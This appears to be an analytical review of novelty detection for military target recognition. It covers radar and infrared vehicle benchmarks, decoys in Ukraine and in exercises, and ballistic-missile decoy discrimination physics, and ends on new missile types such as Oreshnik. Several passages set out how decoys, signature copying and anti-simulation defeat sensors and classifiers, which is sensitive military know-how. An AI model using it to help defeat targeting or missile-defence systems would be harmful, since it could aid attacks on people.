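Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, used SAMPLE+, which adds more MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE. They divided the vehicles into three groups. Ten were mission targets, which the system should name. Three were in-library confusers, which appeared in training only as examples to reject. The rest were out-of-library confusers, which never appeared in training.

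Besides the usual training to name targets, they used a penalty that separates targets from confusers by the length of the feature vector. Apart from a constant multiplier, it is

$$\text{penalty}(x) = \begin{cases} \max(50-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a mission target} \\ \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 & \text{for an in-library confuser} \end{cases}$$

The penalty for a mission target is 100 if its feature vector has length 40, and zero if the length is 50 or more. The penalty for a confuser is zero only if its vector has length zero. The detector then flags any image with a short feature vector, which will catch unseen confusers if their vectors are also short.

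Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on simulated images, with or without 250 real ones, and tested them on the remaining real images. They used either one network or the average of 25:

| Training | AUROC for confusers | Mission targets named correctly | All images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, simulated images only | 82.3% | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25 networks, simulated images only | 79.7% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
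| One network, with 250 real images | 91.2% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25 networks, with 250 real images | 95.2% | 92.2% | 74.0% |

A small number of real images helped far more than extra networks did. Without any real images, combining 25 networks made every result worse.

Although the best AUROC was 95.2%, the system handled only 74.0% of images correctly at the chosen threshold when confusers were included, compared with 92.2% of mission targets named correctly when it did not have to reject anything. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the drop to confusers that the networks mistook for two particular mission targets. They chose the threshold that best separated targets from confusers, which requires examples of confusers.

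The test was probably somewhat easier than one with only unseen vehicle types, because the test set consisted of all the real images left over from training and so presumably included new pictures of the three in-library confusers. The study had no unrelated images, so it shows that some vehicles go undetected but not whether they are harder to detect than something unrelated.

### Known vehicles that look strange

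By contrast, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested foreign images but held out no vehicles. "Latent space" is another name for feature space. They trained ResNet-20 networks on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added, because this helped the networks recognise real images. Their detector used the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, with a threshold meant to keep 99% of familiar images. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined closely.

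| Test images | Flagged as novel | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles with added noise, as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| The same kind of simulated images without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real images of the same ten vehicles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real images of two of the vehicles, from about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Grey photographs of small household-type objects | 100% | Not applicable |
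| Random noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The detector caught every foreign image, even though the threshold was stricter than the usual 95%. Inkawhich's plainly trained classifier failed on very similar inputs, but it used a different score, network and training images. Far novelties in radar are therefore easy for only some detectors.

The false alarms matter more for military use. All four networks flagged many images of vehicles they were trained to recognize, and an alarm often did not mean that the classifier was wrong. One network flagged 92% of the simulated images without noise. It correctly named 91.7% of the images it flagged and 83.2% of those it accepted. At the steep angle, the network with the most alarms was the most accurate, although that set has only 114 images. Alarms were more informative on the real images from ordinary angles, where all four networks made more mistakes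 on flagged images than on accepted ones. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this novelty score is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

Inkawhich found that a change in viewing angle can also make unlisted vehicles hard to detect. Known vehicles at 30° received about the same scores as held-out vehicles at the ordinary angle, so no threshold could catch most held-out vehicles without also rejecting most known ones seen from the steeper angle. This is the same conflict as with the decoy and the striped truck. Rejecting the steep views would discard many correct answers. In a separate test with four vehicle types and 25 training images of each, the classifier with outlier exposure still identified the vehicle correctly in 81% of the steep views.

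### How much depends on the vehicles held out

An average over random splits can hide large differences between vehicles. Lee and Kim held out different groups of MSTAR vehicles while using the same network design and a quarter of the usual training images. They compared several scores, including these two:

| Vehicles held out | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% |
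| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 44.9% | 63.1% |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 71.6% | 84.0% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 46.3% | 91.1% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BRDM-2 | 91.8% | 93.7% |

The first two rows swap the known and unknown vehicles, which took the Mahalanobis detector from good to slightly worse than guessing. Training on more vehicle types did not reliably help, since both scores performed best with the network trained on only three. The Mahalanobis score performed worst in the three splits that held out the BMP-2, but five splits are too few to show that this vehicle was the cause, and the nearest-neighbour score did well in one of those three.

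Lee and Kim's remedy uses the difference between the features of a new image and those of training images. With the Mahalanobis score, this raised the AUROC on the hardest split from 44.9% to 63.1% but lowered it on the reverse split from 91.0% to 86.9%.

The threshold was also difficult to set. Lee and Kim set it at the highest score among each known vehicle's training images. With the full training set and the vehicles in the first row held out, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 92.9%, but this threshold flagged only 8.7% of unknown vehicles while accepting 98.7% of known ones. With a tenth of the training images, the same rule flagged every unknown vehicle and 98% of known ones, because nearly every new image scored higher than all the training images.

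### Infrared images and range profiles

Published results for infrared cameras, which record heat, are more encouraging. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) used the DSIAC collection, with two civilian vehicles and six Soviet-designed military ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on five of the eight vehicles, chosen at random, and held out the other three. The softmax score had an AUROC of 94.3% on infrared images from 1,000 metres, 86.1% from 3,000 metres and 92.0% across all tested distances combined.

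The same score reached only 67.7% when Safaei and colleagues held out four of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Unfamiliar military vehicles are therefore not always harder to detect than new classes of everyday photographs. This may be because DSIAC shows a few vehicles at fixed distances, so its images of a known vehicle vary much less than CIFAR-10's photographs of dogs, for example. The study included no foreign images for comparison.

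The system again made many errors despite a good AUROC. When it had to name one of the five known vehicles or answer "unknown", the softmax method was right on 78.1% of the combined heat images. Safaei and colleagues raised this to 86.4% by adding a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known vehicle, although the AUROC rose by less than one point. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) also adds a second network, which checks the first one's answer and leaves its performance on known objects unchanged.

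Some radars record a high-resolution range profile instead of an image. The profile is a one-dimensional record of how strongly an object reflects at each distance along the radar's line of sight. It is quicker to obtain than a SAR image, so it suits fast-moving radars. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) points out that tests of whether range-profile classifiers can reject unknown targets mostly use relatively clean signals. Such tests are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on a battlefield where an opponent is jamming the radar.

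Work on other radar signals has similar limits. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) compares detectors on the small frequency shifts that moving parts, such as rotor blades, add to an echo. It addresses close novelties directly, but all its signals are simulated.

### What the vehicle tests leave out

There are only ten vehicle types, so holding out three to five leaves just five to seven known ones. Lee and Kim's results show how much the choice of held-out types can change the score. Studies also reuse the same images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

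The images are also about 30 years old and were taken under unusually good conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger radar dataset, argues that many algorithms' peak scores on MSTAR do not show that the recognition problem is solved, because MSTAR's conditions were ideal. In the field, angle, ground, sensor and equipment would change together, and each change could make a known vehicle look strange.

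If all the training images of one vehicle come from the same site, a network can learn to identify the vehicle by the ground around it. A held-out vehicle might then trigger an alarm because its surroundings are unfamiliar, but be missed on familiar ground. The 10-point difference between simulated vehicles on grass and on roads suggests that backgrounds affect novelty scores.

The confusers held out in these tests are ordinary vehicles that happen to resemble the targets. None was designed to copy another vehicle's radar echo, so a detector that flags an unlisted truck may still accept a purpose-built decoy. *A Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network Based on Visual Attention* lists one MSTAR object, SLICY, as a "false target", but SLICY is an arrangement of simple geometric shapes and not an imitation vehicle, and the study's classifier was trained to recognise it as one of nine known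 classes.

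## Decoys

A decoy is an object built to make an opponent mistake it for a real target. Its maker may want the opponent to waste ammunition on it, reveal a firing position or overlook the real target nearby. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) describes decoys ranging from inflatable vehicles to transmitters that copy a command post's radio signals.

Camouflage, adversarial patterns and accidental look-alikes also cause mistaken identifications, but they work differently:

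| | Purpose | Example | Usual novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | To pass as a real target | A wooden rocket launcher | Low, if the copy is good |
| Camouflage | To hide or disguise a real target | Netting, or the stripes on Russian trucks | High, if the sensor records the target at all |
| Adversarial pattern | To make one particular model give a wrong answer | A printed pattern computed from that model's responses | Depends on the model and the detector |
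| Accidental look-alike | None | An unlisted truck that resembles a listed one | Often low |

A decoy reproduces what a sensor would record of a real target, so it can deceive people and several models at once. An adversarial pattern is designed to push a model towards an error. It need not look like a target to a person, and it may fail on a different model.

Chinese military writers make a similar distinction, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. Their "counter-data operations" include changing a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals to match those of another vehicle, while "counter-algorithm operations" use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots.

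### A near novelty by design

The argument that a novelty detector will tend to miss good decoys has three steps:

1. The detector gives high scores to measurements that are unusual for the known classes.
2. The maker of the decoy copies what the sensor measures of a real target.
3. The better the copy, the more ordinary its measurements and the lower its novelty score.

If the copy is perfect, no test of those measurements can do better than guessing.

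The copy doesn't have to be exact, because real targets differ from one another. Take the detector from the earlier worked example, which accepts a measurement between −1.96 and 1.96 when familiar inputs follow N(0,1). If decoys have the same spread but a different average, the detector accepts these shares of them:

| Difference in average, in standard deviations | Decoys accepted as real |
|---|---|
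| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |

The maker therefore only has to bring the decoy within the ordinary variation of real targets.

Decoys are made to resemble a real target, whereas the near novelties in benchmarks resemble known classes by accident, as a tayra resembles a weasel. A decoy maker can compare the decoy with the real target through a similar sensor and correct any differences that stand out. Detectors may therefore miss careful decoys more often than benchmark miss rates suggest, although they may miss crude ones less often.

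### What the maker has to know

A decoy maker can copy only what they know the sensor records. A wooden launcher may look right to a camera and still return the wrong radar echo. A defender who adds a sensor the maker did not expect could catch decoys that worked against the existing sensors.

However, the maker may not need to know much if the sensor is poor. Two US air defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how Ukrainian units build decoys of the Patriot, an American air defence system, from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Jamming and the danger to expensive surveillance aircraft have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, and these decoys look real from a drone at altitude. The video lacks the details that distinguish the copy from the original, so no detector can recover them from the video alone.

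The better a defender's sensors are, the more an attacker needs to know about them to build a convincing decoy. Andrew Sessler and ten other physicists and engineers considered this problem for missile defence in *Countermeasures* (2000), a report for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. They pointed out that the United States had already chosen and publicly described the main sensors for its planned system. They used only open literature for their analysis and assumed that an attacker would do the same.

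The objection is therefore strongest against a sensor that is both good and secret. It is weak against an ordinary camera, because anyone can check the camera's output by flying a similar drone over the decoy.

### Differences in other channels

Cheap decoys usually differ from real targets in some way that another sensor could measure, so a maker has to copy several properties. According to Knight, the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division and students in Georgia worked on portable decoys of the Bradley, an American armoured vehicle, in 2023, with one team each for its appearance, heat and radio emissions.

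An extra channel can help a detector reject many more decoys. Suppose a decoy matches a real vehicle perfectly on camera but differs by 3 standard deviations in heat. A detector that uses only the camera and keeps 95% of real vehicles also accepts 95% of the decoys. If it instead checks both channels, treats them as independent and widens the limits on each to ±2.24 standard deviations, it still keeps 95% of real vehicles but accepts only 22% of the decoys.

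The benefit depends on how much real vehicles vary in the extra channel. A tank with a hot engine looks very different from an unheated dummy, but a tank parked all night may not. If the familiar data includes many cold tanks, the same temperature difference is fewer standard deviations, and more dummies pass.

The owner of a real target can also make decoys harder to distinguish from it by changing how the target behaves. The two officers report that Ukrainian Patriot units strictly limit their radio and radar emissions, which makes their decoys more plausible. A silent decoy would stand out if real units transmitted all the time, but real units are often silent too.

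Some decoys already copy real vehicles' signatures in several channels. Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of military equipment, mostly from China, under a customs code that indicates plastic sheeting instead of steel. The goods include full-size inflatable aircraft, tanks, air defence systems and rocket launchers. Brüggmann writes that such dummies can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar, but gives no test results, so it is unclear how many do this or how well.

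### Teaching the decoy as a class

A defender who has captured or photographed a decoy can add it to the training data as a separate class. The decoy is then no longer novel, so the detector doesn't have to recognise it as strange. Maurin (2026), who fought in Ukraine, accepts this in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, although he now runs a company that develops decoys. He writes that a copied signature may work when an opponent first meets it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as fake.

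Training on labeled examples helps only if the sensor's measurements of decoys and real targets have different distributions. This objection therefore depends on the previous one, because the defender first needs a channel in which the decoy differs from the target, and then enough examples to learn that difference.

Confirmed examples can also be hard to get, because a successful deception can damage the data needed to correct it. In the Patriot case, Ukrainian crews stay near the decoys, move the parts around and attend to them after a strike, which strengthens the Russian belief that the target was real. If Russian engineers then used the strike video to train a classifier, they would label a decoy as a Patriot radar, making the classifier more likely to accept the next decoy. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

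### Dummies and decoy drones in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine show that decoys often draw fire, but they rarely show how often decoys fail. The side that built a decoy has reason to exaggerate its success, and the side that recognized one may publish the video. If a decoy worked perfectly, the opponent's records still list it as a destroyed weapon.

The best-known early case involved wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In August 2022, a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least 10 Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post* (2022). Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* adds that Russian drones found the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea. On the drones' cameras, the copies could look the same as real launchers.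 The figure of 10 comes from one unnamed official on the side that gained from the story, but it is specific and plausible.

The evidence on Patriot decoys is less direct. By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed up to five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The two officers writing for the Modern War Institute treat this as proof that the decoys worked. Some of the claims were clearly false, but Russia may have invented or inflated them, or counted damage to one launcher as the loss of a system, so the mismatch can't be used to estimate how many strikes hit decoys.

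Russia uses decoys in the air on a much larger scale. It sends unarmed foam and wooden drones, called Gerbera and Parodiya, alongside the armed Shahed. Maurin explains that they carry a reflector that makes their radar echo resemble a Shahed's. *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, published by the Associated Press in November 2024, reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent at Ukraine and up to 75% of the new ones from a factory in Russia's Alabuga economic zone. It also reported that radar, marksmen and electronics experts could not distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones in flight. *Operation False Target*, the agency's longer account, describes how the same factory had begun to make drones with thermobaric warheads, which create intense pressure and heat. A defender who ignored suspected decoys would therefore risk letting an especially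 destructive weapon through.

The share of decoys has probably fallen since then. Ukraine's General Staff counted 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds among more than 1,900 drones launched between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). If the military identified the jets correctly, ordinary Shaheds and decoys together made up only a little over 40%, so decoys alone made up less than that. Maurin cited a figure of 50% from media reports a month earlier, although a single week may not be typical.

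The same count shows why a high interception rate can be misleading when decoys are present. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 91% of the other drones, while 255 jets and roughly 70 others got through. But the 91% combines armed Shaheds with decoys. Stopping an armed drone prevents an explosion, but Russia may have wanted Ukraine to shoot down the decoys. The published totals don't separate the two, so they can't show how much of the defence was used on decoys.

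Russian troops have also used decoys to draw attention away from real weapons. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found in late 2026. According to the brigade, Russian troops leave such dummies visible and hide working weapons nearby. When a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for its position and may stop at the first weapon they find.

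In another case, the brigade's spokesperson said, Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter. Even an error-free novelty detector would not help here, because the damaged tank is a real tank and the classifier correctly labels it as one. The mistake is about whether that tank fired, which the classifier does not determine.

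### Whether people or software made the mistake

In most of these cases, people decided what the object was. Russian analysts studied drone video of the Patriot decoys, for example, and Ukrainian operators searched for the hidden guns. These cases show that a decoy can look real through a sensor, which is necessary for deceiving software that uses the same sensor, but they don't show what novelty score the decoy would get. A network could detect a small regularity that a hurried analyst misses, or give a low novelty score to a crude dummy that any analyst would reject.

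A US Army exercise in Germany in early 2025 is the clearest example of deceiving people through more than one channel. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* gives the account of Colonel Josh Glonek, whose brigade ran the deception. The brigade hid its real guns and put radio transmitters beside inflatable ones, sending a signal it knew its opponents were looking for. The opponents detected the signal, sent a drone or a scout to check, saw what looked like artillery and fired on it. This happened three times, and each time the brigade's radars had a chance to locate the guns that had fired.

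The second check failed because the dummy matched in both channels. The check may also have been less independent than it appeared, because a scout told to expect artillery needs less convincing. Glonek did not mention how often the opponents inspected a decoy and left it alone, so we can't calculate a success rate from the three successes.

There are very few public cases of a decoy deceiving software. The closest is a Chinese exercise that Defense One described, held at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. One side set out decoy guns and copied the signatures of units and troops. Its commander said that these deceived both the opponents' sensors and their AI-assisted targeting. The opponents fired at false positions, revealed their own and lost more than half of their fire units. This account comes from the winning commander and leaves out what the AI did, whether people reviewed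 its output and whether it could flag unfamiliar objects.

There is more evidence of what decoys are meant to do than of whether they work. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (November 2026) showed Russian mannequins in military gear, posed as air defence teams along roads in occupied Ukraine. Analysts with the Telegram channel that published the pictures thought the mannequins were "likely" meant to deceive drones that find and attack targets on their own. They offered no evidence that any drone had attacked one. Maurin proposes aiming deception at automated classifiers, but calls this "not an observed result".

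| Case | Who or what the decoys deceived | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden HIMARS, 2022 | Russian drone crews and planners | An anonymous Ukrainian official's count |
| Patriot decoys, 2025 | Russian analysts | Strike video, and claims that exceed the number of batteries |
| US exercise, 2025 | Opposing troops | The deceiving commander's count of three |
| Chinese exercise | Sensors and AI-assisted targeting | The winning commander's account |
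| Mannequins, 2026 | Nobody, so far as is known | Analysts' guess about the purpose |

The field evidence therefore supports the claim that decoys can produce sensor data that matches a real target's. Predictions about whether a trained novelty detector would catch them are still based mostly on benchmarks and theory.

### Why light and heavy objects travel together in space

Missile defence engineers debated decoys long before neural networks were common. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases its warhead. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the warhead coasts through space for about 20 to 30 minutes. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system tries to destroy the warhead during this time by hitting it with a small spacecraft called a kill vehicle.

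A missile defense system must first find the warhead among the objects that travel with it. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, calls this task discrimination. Its definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes telling the warhead from debris, such as rocket stages and fuel tanks, as well as from deliberate decoys.

On the ground, a full-size dummy can be light because nobody weighs it. In space, the reason is that an object's path doesn't depend on its weight. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier object, but the heavier object also needs more force to accelerate, so its mass m cancels out:

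$$a = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from its centre. Two objects that start from the same place at the same velocity therefore follow the same path.

Air would separate them. Drag slows an object by

$$a_{\text{drag}} = \frac{\rho v^2 C_D A}{2m}$$

where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C_D a number that depends on its shape, and A its cross-sectional area. Here m does not cancel. If two objects have the same shape and size but one has a hundredth of the mass, it slows 100 times as sharply. In space, ρ is practically zero, and so is the drag on both.

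Mass would be excellent for telling a warhead from a light decoy, but an object's path through space doesn't depend on its mass. The difference in mass becomes detectable when the objects enter the atmosphere, about 100 km up and less than a minute before the warhead reaches its target. Sessler and colleagues warn that this may be too late for a defence whose interceptors work only above the atmosphere.

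### Simulation and anti-simulation

Most people think of a decoy as a replica, which Sessler and colleagues define as a much lighter object that the defence's sensors can't distinguish from a warhead. Making the decoy resemble the warhead is called simulation. A replica must match the warhead in every property that the sensors measure well enough to distinguish the two, but it need not look the same to the human eye.

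Replica decoys have a weakness if the defence can compare all the objects. Suppose an attacker releases 20 identical decoys and one warhead that differs from them slightly. The defence may not know exactly what a warhead looks like, but it can pick out the one object that doesn't match the rest. The attacker can avoid this by making the decoys differ from each other, which Sessler and colleagues call signature diversity. No object then stands out, so the decoys don't need to be perfect copies of the warhead.

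Anti-simulation disguises the real warhead as a decoy, the reverse of the usual approach. The standard example is a warhead inside a balloon, released together with empty balloons. The empty balloons only have to look like the one holding the warhead. This is much easier than building a convincing replica of a warhead, because the attacker controls the appearance of both objects.

Anti-simulation poses a different problem for a detector than simulation does. Here, the Neyman–Pearson ratio divides the probability of a measurement among decoys by its probability among warheads. Simulation changes only the numerator, bringing decoys closer to the familiar distribution, so a threshold that keeps 95% of warheads still does so. Anti-simulation also changes the denominator, so the defence's estimate of it, based on what it knows about undisguised warheads, is wrong. If the disguise shifts a measurement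 far enough, the detector rejects nearly every real warhead.

The danger is greatest when the defence discards unlikely objects early. Sessler and colleagues describe bulk filtering, in which sensors quickly reject anything that is a poor match for the expected warhead, leaving more time to study the remaining objects. This works well against debris, but it can also reject a disguised warhead before anyone examines it closely. In effect, bulk filtering detects novel objects and then ignores them, and a disguised warhead is a known object with a strange appearance, like the striped truck.

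### The dispute over missile defence

Sessler and colleagues concluded in 2000 that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the planned US missile defence. They relied partly on a 1999 estimate in which US intelligence agencies judged that such countries could develop countermeasures, including simple balloon decoys, by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

The Pentagon replied in July 2000 that the critics did not have enough data to judge the system. According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), the Pentagon also argued that a decoy can copy some aspects of a warhead, such as its heat, speed, radar reflection or size, but can't copy all of them unless it has a real warhead's size and weight. This objection about other channels has some force, because although weight doesn't affect an object's path in space, it can affect how the object spins or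 how fast its temperature changes. A defence with several good sensors and enough time might detect such differences.

The reply is weaker against anti-simulation, where the warhead is disguised and the decoy doesn't have to copy a bare one. The defence would have to detect the warhead's effect through the disguise, and its success would depend on the quality of the disguise and the sensors. Neither side can prove its case in public because the relevant details are secret.

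Missile engineers also disagreed about how easy countermeasures are to build. In July 2000, Uzi Rubin informally circulated a critique of *Countermeasures* that he said he had prepared with a small team of experienced engineers. Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, who had worked on the original report, replied that his points were either technically invalid or misdescribed their assumptions. The exchange is harder for outsiders to judge because Rubin did not publish his critique.

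The physicists' case has changed little since then. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), revised in February 2025, examined whether US defences could stop one North Korean ICBM or ten launched in quick succession. It concluded that no system developed so far had been shown to work against realistic ICBM threats, and described effective discrimination by the current system as one of its "untested aspirations". Discrimination is difficult partly because a warhead and the objects around it appear as points to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor until the last few seconds. Current kill vehicles also have little ability to receive and use data from other sensors during flight, although the next design should improve this.

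CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that decoys alone come in many types, so success against one type would be weak evidence about the others. The physicists acknowledge, however, that North Korea's countermeasures are not public. Their argument shows that effective decoys are physically possible and that North Korea could probably build them, but not that it has built any that work.

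The two studies are also less independent than they look. Steve Fetter worked on both, and a co-chair of the later one works partly for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The later study also cites the earlier one to support its claim that balloons can mimic a warhead's signatures.

The US Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the American Physical Society's conclusion when the study was first published in 2022. The agency pointed Breaking Defense to a positive report by the Pentagon's testing office, praise from senior officers and recent successful tests (*No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats*, 2022).

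How much those tests prove depends on the decoys in them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019) examined the public record of intercept tests from 1999 to 2018 and found three problems:

- The decoys looked very different from the warhead to the kill vehicle's sensor.
- The kill vehicle received information in advance about how the objects would look.
- Testers stopped using the decoys that had been hard to distinguish in early tests.

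In novelty-detection terms, these tests used far novelties, and the defence had examples beforehand. Such tests are useful because they show that a kill vehicle can find and hit an object in space, which is difficult even without decoys. But they provide little evidence about close decoys that the defence hasn't seen before. The Union of Concerned Scientists has long opposed the programme, so its choice of emphasis deserves some caution, but the Missile Defense Agency's reported reply doesn't cite a public test against difficult, unannounced decoys.

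In *Golden Dome*, its 2025 assessment of the planned US system of that name, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that Israel's missile-defence record against short-range rockets and Iranian ballistic missiles is not evidence that the US could stop ICBMs. The physics supports this at least for simple rockets, which spend much or all of their flight in air, where light decoys would quickly fall behind.

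### A wasted shot and a dismissed warhead

A detector that accepts a decoy causes a wasted shot, while one that rejects a disguised warhead lets a real weapon through. The cost of a wasted shot depends mainly on how many shots remain. Sessler and colleagues imagine an attack with 2 warheads and 500 decoys against 250 interceptors. If the defence can't tell the objects apart, and every interceptor hits what it is aimed at, the chance of stopping a particular warhead is 250/502, or just under 50%. The chance of stopping both is

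$$\frac{250}{502}\times\frac{249}{501}\approx 25\%$$

so at least one gets through about 75% of the time. Even partial discrimination would help greatly. If sensors could correctly rule out 400 of the decoys without dismissing a warhead, only 102 objects would remain, and the defence could fire two interceptors at each.

The existing US system has far fewer interceptors. The American Physical Society puts the number at 44, at about $70 million each, with four or five to be fired at every object the sensors can't rule out. That is enough for 8 to 11 objects. The planned replacement will carry several kill vehicles on each interceptor, so it can attack more objects, but this doesn't help it identify the warhead.

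Dismissing a nuclear warhead is a much worse error, since a single one could kill a million people in a large city. A simple decision rule shows what this means for the threshold. Let p be the probability that an object is real, L the loss if it gets through and c the cost of a shot. If a shot always works, it is worth firing whenever

$$pL > c$$

If L is 10,000 times c, the defence should fire at anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a warhead. When interceptors are scarce, c also includes the risk of having none left for a later warhead, so the defence can't follow this rule for long against many decoys.

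The usual 95% retention is therefore far too low. If an attack contains ten undisguised warheads and errors are independent, a detector that keeps 95% of warheads has a 40% chance of dismissing at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% requires keeping about 99.9% of warheads, which in the single-measurement example means widening the limits from ±1.96 to ±3.29. The wider limits also let less accurate decoys pass more often. A decoy that differs by 3 standard deviations would pass 61% of the time instead of 15%.

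Ukraine has the same problem with drones, but it can make the less serious error, attacking a decoy, cheaper. Maurin puts the price of a Russian decoy drone below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Firing these missiles at every decoy would soon exhaust the defence. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500. With enough of them, a crew can attack every drone that might be armed without first deciding which ones are.

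## New missile types and modified versions of known ones

A new missile often resembles an older one because its engineers reused the older one's engines, stages or launcher to avoid developing everything again. Unlike a decoy, which is made to look like a real target, a new missile can resemble an older one without anyone intending to deceive. A detector trained on the older missile may still classify the new one's launch as familiar, even when its range, payload or purpose is different.

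There appears to be no public test of a trained novelty detector on launches of new missile types. The statements below about what a detector would register are therefore inferences from published accounts of the missiles and sensors.

### What sensors record during a flight

Early-warning satellites detect infrared light from a rocket's hot exhaust. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the US satellites of the time scanned the Earth once every 10 seconds, so one satellite would observe a three-minute engine burn about 18 times. Russian satellites watched the US missile fields at a shallow angle, against the black of space. This reduced false alarms from reflected sunlight, but the atmosphere hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 to 15 km.

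Once the engines stop, the bright exhaust disappears and the warning system depends more on ground radars. A radar cannot see over the horizon. If we ignore the slight bending of radar waves, it can see an object at height h from a distance of about

$$d \approx \sqrt{2Rh}$$

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. An object 500 km up is visible from about 2,500 km away, but one at 50 km only from about 800 km.

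Different kinds of novelty can therefore show up at different times:

| Part of the flight | What sensors can record | What could first look different |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burning | Brightness, burn times, acceleration | A changed engine or a missing stage |
| Just after the engines stop | Speed, direction, predicted landing point | A different range or payload weight |
| Later flight | Number and movement of released objects | Several warheads instead of one, or a glider that leaves its predicted path |
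| After impact | Craters and wreckage | What the payload was |

A measurable difference may still be too ordinary to raise an alarm. A rocket stage gains speed according to

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{end}}}$$

where v_e is the speed of the exhaust and the two masses are those before and after the burn. Suppose a last stage weighs 0.5 tonnes empty, burns 5 tonnes of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2.8 km/s. With a payload of 1 tonne it gains 4.11 km/s, and with 0.9 tonnes it gains 4.26 km/s. But known missiles also fly with different loads and to different ranges. If their final speeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 km/s, the lighter payload shifts the speed by just one standard deviation. The detector from the earlier worked example would accept 83% of such flights as familiar.

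### Oreshnik and its ancestors

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired Oreshnik, a missile with six warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*, Singh said the missile's design derived from the RS-26 Rubezh, a Russian intercontinental missile, but also called it "a new type of lethal capability". The RS-26 itself came from an earlier intercontinental missile, the RS-24 Yars, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026).

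CSIS's *Oreshnik* reports that some Western analysts think Russia removed one of the RS-26's stages, which shortened its range. If they are right and the other stages are unchanged, the missile's burns would match those in a detector's RS-26 training data until the point when the removed stage would have ignited.

The flight was also unusual for reasons unrelated to the missile's type. It covered only about 800 km, and CSIS infers from the reported 15-minute flight time that the path was probably unusually steep. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Russia had tested the RS-26 at ranges over 5,500 km. A detector trained on those tests might have flagged an ordinary RS-26 on the same short, steep path, so an alarm would have been weak evidence of a new type.

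Experts had trouble naming the missile too. CSIS notes that Ukrainian officials first took it for an intercontinental missile. According to the National Strategic Research Institute's *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro*, Ukraine's military intelligence then said it probably belonged to a system called Kedr. Some of these names may refer to the same design, but anyone compiling training data would have had to choose among them.

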